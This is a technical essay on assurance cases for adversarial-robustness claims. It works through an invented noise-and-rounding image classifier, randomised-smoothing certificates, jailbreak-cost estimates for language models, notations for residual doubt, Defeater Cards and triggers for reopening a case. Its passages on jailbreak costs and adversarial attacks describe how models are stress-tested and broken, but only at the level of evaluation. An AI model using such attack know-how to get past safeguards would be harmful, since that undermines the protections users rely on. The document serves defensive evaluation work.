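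Limiting the attacker's resources is more useful. If the classifier runs on a remote server, the developers might claim 50% robust accuracy against anyone who sees only the labels and sends at most 10,000 queries per image. White-box attacks would then be outside the claim, and the server could enforce the query limit. This claim raises new doubts, though, because an attacker might open many accounts or steal the weights. D7 also remains, since an unlisted attack might need only 5,000 queries.

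The limit can also be expressed in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable way around a language model's safeguards. The testers found none with an estimated cost below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. A buyer can compare those figures with what an attacker stands to gain, which is hard to do with a bare statement that some attacks failed.

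*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying paper, points out that calculating cost as total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found can mislead, because a real attacker may need only one and some of those found may be minor variants of each other. It therefore also estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak. Any such figure will be too high if the testers overlooked a cheaper method. Unlike the claim about the worst image within a budget, a claim about cost can also become false without any change to the model, because search gets cheaper.

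Narrowing the claim also requires a clear boundary, such as "no pixel changes by more than 8/255", which a script can check. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that problems in language-model security are less clearly defined than the older image problems. Without an exact definition of a successful attack, a developer can't specify exactly which attacks a narrower claim leaves out.

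### Replacing tests with a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a particular image. Randomised smoothing can provide one for almost any classifier f. It builds a new classifier g, which makes many noisy copies of the image, uses f to label each copy and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

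Suppose that f gives the top class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r too. The worst case for the defender is that the copies f labels correctly all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker pushes the cloud straight across it. The correct share then falls to

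$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other arrangement is worse. The share stays above one half, and g's answer stays the same, as long as r is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.32. R is an ℓ2 distance, the overall length of the change.

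The proof doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't use gradients either, so gradient masking can't affect it. The share of images that g classifies correctly with a large enough R is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Within its limits, a certificate removes D7, which none of the other responses can do for a claim about every permitted attack.

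Those limits are a serious problem for the invented classifier. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, more than five times the example's radius of 0.32. That radius covers a uniform change of only about 1.5 levels per value instead of eight. More sampling wouldn't be enough, because with σ = 0.25 the certified radius would be only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence even if f labeled all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly. More noise extends the radius but also obscures the image, so f makes more mistakes. The developers could probably certify a smaller budget, or the full budget for a smaller share of images, but either claim would be weaker than the one they want.

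Their preprocessor also works in the wrong order, rounding before it adds noise. Rounding can turn a tiny change into a jump of a whole level, so the theorem covers changes to the rounded image but not to the original. If they added normally distributed noise first and then rounded, the rounding would be part of f and the theorem would apply. But that would be a different classifier, and they would have to repeat their earlier tests.

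A certificate still leaves doubts, starting with the threat model. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image or changes it by more than R. Such an attack doesn't refute the certified claim, but it may matter to a user.

The certificates are also subject to statistical error, because nobody can compute p exactly and the evaluator estimates a lower bound from a sample. To support a bound of 0.9 at 99.9% confidence, about 930 of 1,000 noisy copies must receive the right label. Each bound still has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high, so an evaluator who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten faulty certificates. This doubt is much easier to accept than D7, because its size is known and more sampling reduces it.

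The implementation may differ from the theorem too. The theorem defines g by a vote over all possible noise, but a deployed version might use only 100 draws. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may win only slightly more than half the time, so a vote over 100 draws could easily pick the wrong class. A programmer might also reuse the same noise or apply it at the wrong step.

Finally, the proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. After rounding, the set of noisy images a computer can produce may depend slightly on the original image. A network's output could in principle depend on those differences and so change within the certified radius. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a proof should exclude unlikely cases too, so a careful certificate has to account for rounding.

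### Accepting the doubt

If the developers can't certify the claim and don't want to narrow it, they can accept D7 as residual doubt and plan to reopen the case when someone finds a relevant attack. This is often the most sensible choice, because the classifier may be useful even if the claim later turns out to be false, and Assurance 2.0 already lets a reviewer add a new doubt to a finished case. For a system that sorts holiday photographs, waiting for a better attack would do little harm.

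The plan works only if the developers hear about the attack before it does much harm. Researchers publish their attacks, but criminals may not, and a successful adversarial image can look like an ordinary mistake in the logs. Reopening the case also can't undo the harm. A classifier that controls a vehicle therefore needs a stronger reason for accepting D7 than one that sorts photographs, and it probably needs a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the same claim.

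The developers must also be able to run the old model again. When Carlini and colleagues built their benchmark, they found 211 papers with suitable defenses and public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Missing instructions and outdated software caused most of the failures. For the other 165, a reviewer with a new attack would have had trouble checking whether the old claim was still true.

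## How is the remaining doubt recorded?

If the developers of the invented classifier accept D7, the doubt about attacks missing from their list, how they record it depends on their method for building the assurance case. In eliminative argumentation, an accepted doubt stays attached to the claim and lowers the confidence they can state in it. In Assurance 2.0, evaluators set the doubt aside once the developers have justified doing so, and the case can close.

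### Three notations

Diemert and colleagues use three labels in their diagrams. "OK" marks evidence that they accept without further doubt, "Res" marks a defeater that remains as residual doubt, and "UNA" marks evidence that isn't available yet. In their introductory example, they argue that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One defeater is that the air may be too dry. They answer it by pointing to a storm over the Pacific, but the wind might change or the storm might not reach the city. They offer evidence against both possibilities, but each piece of evidence has an unresolved doubt, which they label "Res". Another defeater, that the day may be too warm, ends in evidence labelled "OK".

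Every "Res" adds to the case's overall residual doubt. The classifier's developers would put "Res" on D7 and "OK" on the comparison of the tested and deployed files. They might also put "UNA" on a report they have commissioned from an independent team of attackers (an invented example). Including missing evidence in the diagram lets readers see what could raise confidence later.

In Assurance 2.0, developers record an accepted doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and colleagues define this as a defeater that has no supporting argument of its own and that the developers have designated and justified as a residual risk. The justification must explain why the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. Evaluators then treat the defeater as false, as if it had been refuted. Without the designation, the same defeater would count as an uninvestigated doubt and keep the whole case open.

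The developers could instead write D7 as an assumption, "No unlisted attack succeeds", which evaluators would treat as true. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same choice for a system built to withstand two faults. Its engineers can assume that no more than two will occur and attach a probability to that assumption, or they can attach an unresolved defeater to the step that leaves out a third fault. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because it acknowledges the concern more openly. This is also a good reason to write D7 as a defeater, because a reader could easily skim past an assumption.

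The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is an established way of drawing assurance cases as linked goals and evidence. Diemert and colleagues complain that traditional notations like GSN cannot express residual risk. The third edition of the GSN standard, published in 2021, does at least let a reviewer draw a challenge to the argument. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour their own method, the challenge is a special arrow that can point at a box or another arrow. Pointing at an arrow suits D7, which disputes the step between the removed defeaters and the claim. A large X marks any goal or link that a challenge has refuted.

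GSN has no separate value for a goal that is merely in doubt. Under the standard, experts judge how far a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument, and each team decides whether to keep challenges in the finished diagram. Two teams could therefore both follow the standard, but only one deliver a diagram that includes D7.

| | Eliminative argumentation | Assurance 2.0 | GSN, third edition |
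|---|---|---|---|
| How a doubt appears | A defeater attached to a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference rule | A defeater pointing at any node | A challenge arrow pointing at a node or another arrow |
| What happens once the team accepts it | It keeps the label "Res" and adds to the overall doubt | Evaluators treat it as false | The team decides |
| Whether it stays in the finished case | Yes | Yes, though the software can hide it | The team decides |

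### Four kinds of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the part of the argument that might be faulty. A deductiveness doubt is that the lower claims could all be true without guaranteeing the claim above them. For example, the argument for a system built to tolerate two faults has a deductiveness doubt because a third fault could occur.

An evidential doubt is a small but systematic concern about a type of evidence. For example, tools that analyse code without running it raise many false alarms. People have to review these by hand, and they sometimes dismiss a real fault. Bloomfield and Rushby see some merit in recording such a concern as a residual doubt. If engineers instead lowered their confidence slightly in each result, nobody would notice how many results share the weakness.

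An interior doubt is a doubt about whether a reasoning step applies to this case, even though its logic is valid. If the only problem is an unconvincing written justification, the developers may sometimes accept the doubt as residual. If they suspect the step is wrong, they have to investigate.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tentatively adds a fourth kind, contextual doubt, which comes from outside conditions that the system's developers don't control. It is related to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which engineers intend a system to work safely.

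The table applies these kinds to what is left over in the classifier's case.

| Leftover doubt | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D7, an attack class missing from the list | Deductiveness | Removing every listed defeater doesn't guarantee the claim |
| Failed attacks may have missed adversarial inputs (D3, D5 and D6) | Evidential | The weakness affects every failed attack |
| The 51% comes from a sample of photographs | Evidential | Another sample would give a slightly different figure |
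| Averaged gradients may mislead the attack (D2) | Interior | Averaging works poorly if different noise draws have different weaknesses |
| An attacker may resubmit an image until the noise favours them | Contextual | The customer decides how many attempts to allow |

The doubt behind D3, D5 and D6 could also count as interior, because it concerns the step from a failed attack to the conclusion that there are few adversarial inputs. Calling it evidential lets the developers record the shared weakness once instead of three times.

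The doubt about averaged gradients is a suspicion that a step is wrong, so the developers can't simply accept it. They run an attack that groups the noise draws by weakness, and it breaks none of the 5,100 surviving images (an invented figure). That attack can fail for reasons unrelated to D2, so their confidence in removing D2 stays moderate.

### Small doubts that add up

If an argument has no gaps, and its evidence and reasoning are sound, its top claim is true. The claim can therefore be false only if at least one of the doubts is justified, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. With C for the claim, Bloomfield and Rushby derive

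$$P(\neg C)\ \le\ P(\text{deductiveness doubts})+P(\text{evidential doubts})+P(\text{interior doubts})$$

Suppose the developers put these at 25%, 15% and 2% (all invented). The chance that the claim is false is then at most 42%, even if the doubts are related. But this limit holds only if the developers have identified every residual doubt correctly. The formula also omits contextual doubt. That makes sense for the classifier, because an attacker who resubmits images would make the claim less useful to a customer without making it false.

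In an August 2025 note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation to calculate confidence in a whole case by multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. They now prefer newer methods based on why the lower claims support the upper one, which they describe as significantly more precise. The limit above is still valid, but the true probability may be far below it.

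They also sort residual risks into four levels:

- A significant risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developers must eliminate or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold on its own, but many such risks together might exceed it.
- A manageable class of risks consists of minor ones whose number and combined severity are below the threshold.
- A negligible class stays below the threshold even when such doubts are common, like style warnings from a code checker.

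Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the final assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten alarms that people have to review by hand might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

Small doubts also add up under the classifier's scoring rule. One image that passes the majority test by luck hardly matters, but if a thousand images each had a one in ten chance of passing by luck, about a hundred would pass, which is the developers' entire margin. The developers should therefore record how many surviving images scored close to half.

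D7 is harder to place on this scale, because the developers would need to estimate both its likelihood and its consequences. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Assurance 2.0 doesn't appear to include a method for this. The paper gives the example of new kinds of cyberattack that an AI system might make possible. Developers can't test the system's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has imagined, so they plan to monitor for new attacks after release and take the system offline within seven days. Any residual doubt about whether the monitoring is fast enough also needs a risk assessment, but nobody can estimate the harm from an unimagined attack. The paper suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning an argument that the system could cope with whatever happens.

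The developers can make that argument if, in this invented example, the classifier only sorts users' holiday photographs into albums and users can move a misfiled photograph by hand. In a vehicle, the same doubt would count as significant, and the developers couldn't accept it as residual under Assurance 2.0.

### Defeater Cards

A label like "Res" takes up little space in a diagram, but it doesn't explain who accepted the doubt or why. Gohar and colleagues propose a separate one-page card for each defeater. At the top are an identifier, a version number, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. The rest of the card answers six questions:

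- What is the doubt, which part of the case does it affect, and how did someone find it?
- Why does it matter, what does it assume, and how severe is it?
- Who assessed it, with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise, how often, and at what stage of the system's life?
- Where does it apply, in terms of components and operating conditions?
- How do engineers monitor or reduce it, how reliable is their response, and what risk remains?

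The status field can be misleading on its own, so a reader has to look at the residual risks to know what a status means. One of the two published examples, about a DNA logic circuit, has the status "mitigated", but its residual risks include sensitivity to temperature and timing errors that may build up when several circuits run in sequence. The other example, about a drone's sensors, has the status "open" even though it describes a mitigation.

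The template also lacks two fields that D7 needs. The first is for events that should prompt a new assessment. Gohar and colleagues include these events in their criteria for good documentation, but put them under "How?", and the drone card doesn't list any. The second is for an owner, because an accepted doubt about future attacks needs someone to watch for them. "Who?" covers the people who assessed the doubt, and Gohar and colleagues recommend recording their professional background but not their identity, to protect privacy. Naming a role as the owner would also protect privacy, and the entry would still work after the person in that role leaves.

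Gohar and colleagues based the template on 46 papers and their own experience with assurance cases. Two of them coded the papers independently, and the team arrived at 16 criteria. They then filled in the drone and DNA cards and published twelve more, covering seven systems. This shows that people can use the format in very different fields. But the team that designed the cards also tested them, and user studies are still to come. The team reports that reviewers could read and understand the cards, but gives no measurements. We don't know whether reviewers find more flaws with the cards than without them, or whether two teams would fill in the same card in the same way.

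The drone example from Gohar and colleagues shows that a completed card can still contain mistakes. In the text, the defeater challenges claim G1.2, but the card lists the affected claim as C3.2 and words it slightly differently. A checking tool could catch this kind of error, and Gohar and colleagues suggest that tools could fill in most of the basic details.

### Choosing defeaters to look rigorous

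Gohar and colleagues warn that cards don't prevent "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make a case look stronger. Even if every card were accurate, the classifier's developers could mislead readers by dropping D7 and reporting that they had removed all six defeaters on their list. They could also write careful cards for easily answered doubts, such as a corrupted test image, and give only one line to the 200 images that the white-box attack missed.

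This can happen even when developers are honest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that people who build a case for their own system are trying to reach a particular conclusion, which affects what evidence they look for. The paper recommends reviewers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, first inside the organisation and then outside it. It cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in that review partly attributed the discovery to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

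Gohar and colleagues suggest outside assessment, formal criteria for completeness, and software that extracts possible defeaters from logs and past failures. For the classifier, the most useful history would be published attacks on defenses that use rounding or noise. A reviewer could compare these attacks with the developers' list and ask about anything missing. The developers should also log every attack they started, including abandoned ones, because an attack that crashed provides no evidence about robustness but may reveal a gap in the testing. The log should include dismissed defeaters too, since rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones, as Gohar and colleagues note.

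### Treating an accepted doubt as false

The strongest reason to treat an accepted doubt as false is that someone has to decide whether to use the system. Every real case contains some doubt, because no hazard analysis or human review is perfect. If every unresolved doubt left the top claim unsupported, as an ordinary defeater does in Assurance 2.0, no case could be completed. Bloomfield and Rushby instead require confidence that no remaining doubt would change the decision. A doubt with negligible risk meets that requirement even if nobody can refute it.

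In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby require developers who set a doubt aside as residual to consider that they may have been wrong to do so. The likelihood of that mistake, combined with its worst consequences, must be below the threshold for concern. Bloomfield, Rushby and their colleagues also quote the researcher Shankar, who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On that view, a finished case should present the reasons for a decision without taking the reader through every dispute that led to it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that some evaluators may still want to see those disputes.

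Diemert and colleagues keep accepted doubts visible in the diagram because developers tend to look for evidence that their system is safe. These doubts explain why confidence is less than complete, warn the people who will bear the risk, and show where new evidence would help. Field reports can lower confidence by making a defeater more credible, and engineers can use those reports more easily if the defeater is still in the diagram.

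Recording an unresolved doubt is a separate problem from deciding how much it should lower confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether resolving a doubt raises confidence, as eliminative argumentation assumes, or only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it.

In practice, Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation both keep the remaining doubt and allow the system to go into use. But someone who reads only the top-level claim could get a different impression from each, because Assurance 2.0 would report the claim as true and eliminative argumentation would report it with a doubt attached.

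The eliminative version is more accurate for D7. Treating D7 as false means claiming that no unlisted attack would reduce robust accuracy below 50%, which the developers have no good reason to believe. Misfiling a photograph does little harm, which is a reason to use the classifier, but that doesn't make the 50% figure more likely to be true. Assurance 2.0's rule works better for the claims it usually deals with, about safety or critical failures, because those claims are partly about the size of the harm.

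If the developers keep the two claims separate, they can accept D7 as a residual risk for the claim that the classifier is good enough to sort albums and leave it unresolved for the claim of 50% robust accuracy.

### The completed record

The record below combines the test results with a Defeater Card for D7 and adds separate fields for the decision and the owner. Every entry is invented.

| Field | Entry |
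|---|---|
| Claim | At least 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 against an attacker who knows everything except the random draws |
| Scoring rule | An image counts as correct if the classifier gives the right label on more than half of the noise draws |
| Tested system | Version 1.0, with hashes of the weights, preprocessing code and settings |
| Result | 5,100 of 10,000 test images (51%) survive every attack |
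| 95% interval | About 50.0% to 52.0% for similar photographs under the same attacks, with no allowance for better attacks |
| Removed defeaters | D1 and D4 with high confidence, D2 with moderate confidence, and D3, D5 and D6 with low confidence |
| Remaining defeater | D7, "Unless an attack class missing from this list succeeds" |
| Status of D7 | Open |
| What? | D7 affects the step from the removed defeaters to the claim. The developers raised it because new attacks have broken many earlier defenses |
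| Why? | Another 101 broken images would make the claim false. The likelihood is unknown and the harm in this use is low |
| Who? | Two machine-learning engineers and one outside security researcher assessed it |
| When? | At any time after release, if someone develops or discovers a suitable attack |
| Where? | The whole classifier, when it sorts users' photographs into albums |
| How? | The owner checks new publications every month, and users can correct any label. An attack that nobody publishes could still go unnoticed |
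| Decision | Accepted for sorting albums only. This is not a finding that D7 is false |
| Owner | Head of model security |
| Accepted consequence | An attacker could get more than half of such photographs misfiled. Users would have to move them by hand, and no other system relies on the labels |
| Awaited evidence | A report from an independent team of attackers, due in six months |
| Next review | Twelve months after release, or sooner if an event below occurs |

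The 51% and its interval should always appear next to D7, because a reader who sees them alone may conclude that the true figure is very unlikely to be below 50%.

The record should also include the low grades for D3, D5 and D6, because a reader who saw only D7 would underestimate the doubt. The developers removed those three defeaters by running attacks that failed, and a better version of a listed attack could reinstate one as easily as a new attack could.

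An assessor can then add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, which judges the system and gives reasons. Their suggested headings include the doubts the assessor explored and the evidence that could prove the case wrong. Here, that evidence would be altered versions of 101 of the surviving images, each within the 8/255 budget and mislabelled on at least half of the noise draws. If someone produces them, the developers have to record the claim as false, not just reopen the case.

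### Events that reopen the case

A useful trigger is an event the owner can recognise without judging how serious it is. "A significant new attack" is too vague, because someone who wants to avoid more work can always call an attack insignificant. The table lists more specific events, which are also invented.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a break of a defense that rounds its inputs or adds noise to them | D7 | Adapt the attack to the classifier and run it within 30 days |
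| The developers change the weights, rounding levels, noise or supporting software | D4 and every attack result | Redesign the white-box attack for the new version and repeat all the tests |
| Someone finds an error in the attack or scoring code | The results from that code | Correct the error and rescore the saved images |
| An automated attack agent breaks at least half the defenses in a public benchmark | D3, D5, D6 and D7 | Run the agent against the classifier |
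| Another product starts to use the labels | The accepted consequence | Reassess the harm before the product launches |
| The service receives many near-identical copies of one photograph | The contextual doubt about repeated attempts | Limit resubmissions and examine the images |

If someone publishes a break of a similar preprocessor, the developers should report the claim as under review until they have tested the attack on this classifier, which may not be vulnerable. Developers of other products may have copied the 50% figure, so the owner also needs a list of people to notify.

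A change of use can matter even if nobody discovers an attack. Suppose a second team uses the labels to decide which photographs a child's account can display. The 51% result would be the same, but the developers' reason for accepting D7, that misfiled photographs do little harm, would no longer be true.

The fixed review date covers events that the owner fails to notice. A year without reported attacks is only weak evidence against D7. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aircraft makers can build confidence gradually, by flying a few aircraft for a few months and using their safe operation to justify flying more. Weather and worn parts test an aircraft in normal use, but the photo albums may have gone the whole year without an attempted attack. The reviewer should therefore ask what attacks people attempted before counting the year in the classifier's favour.
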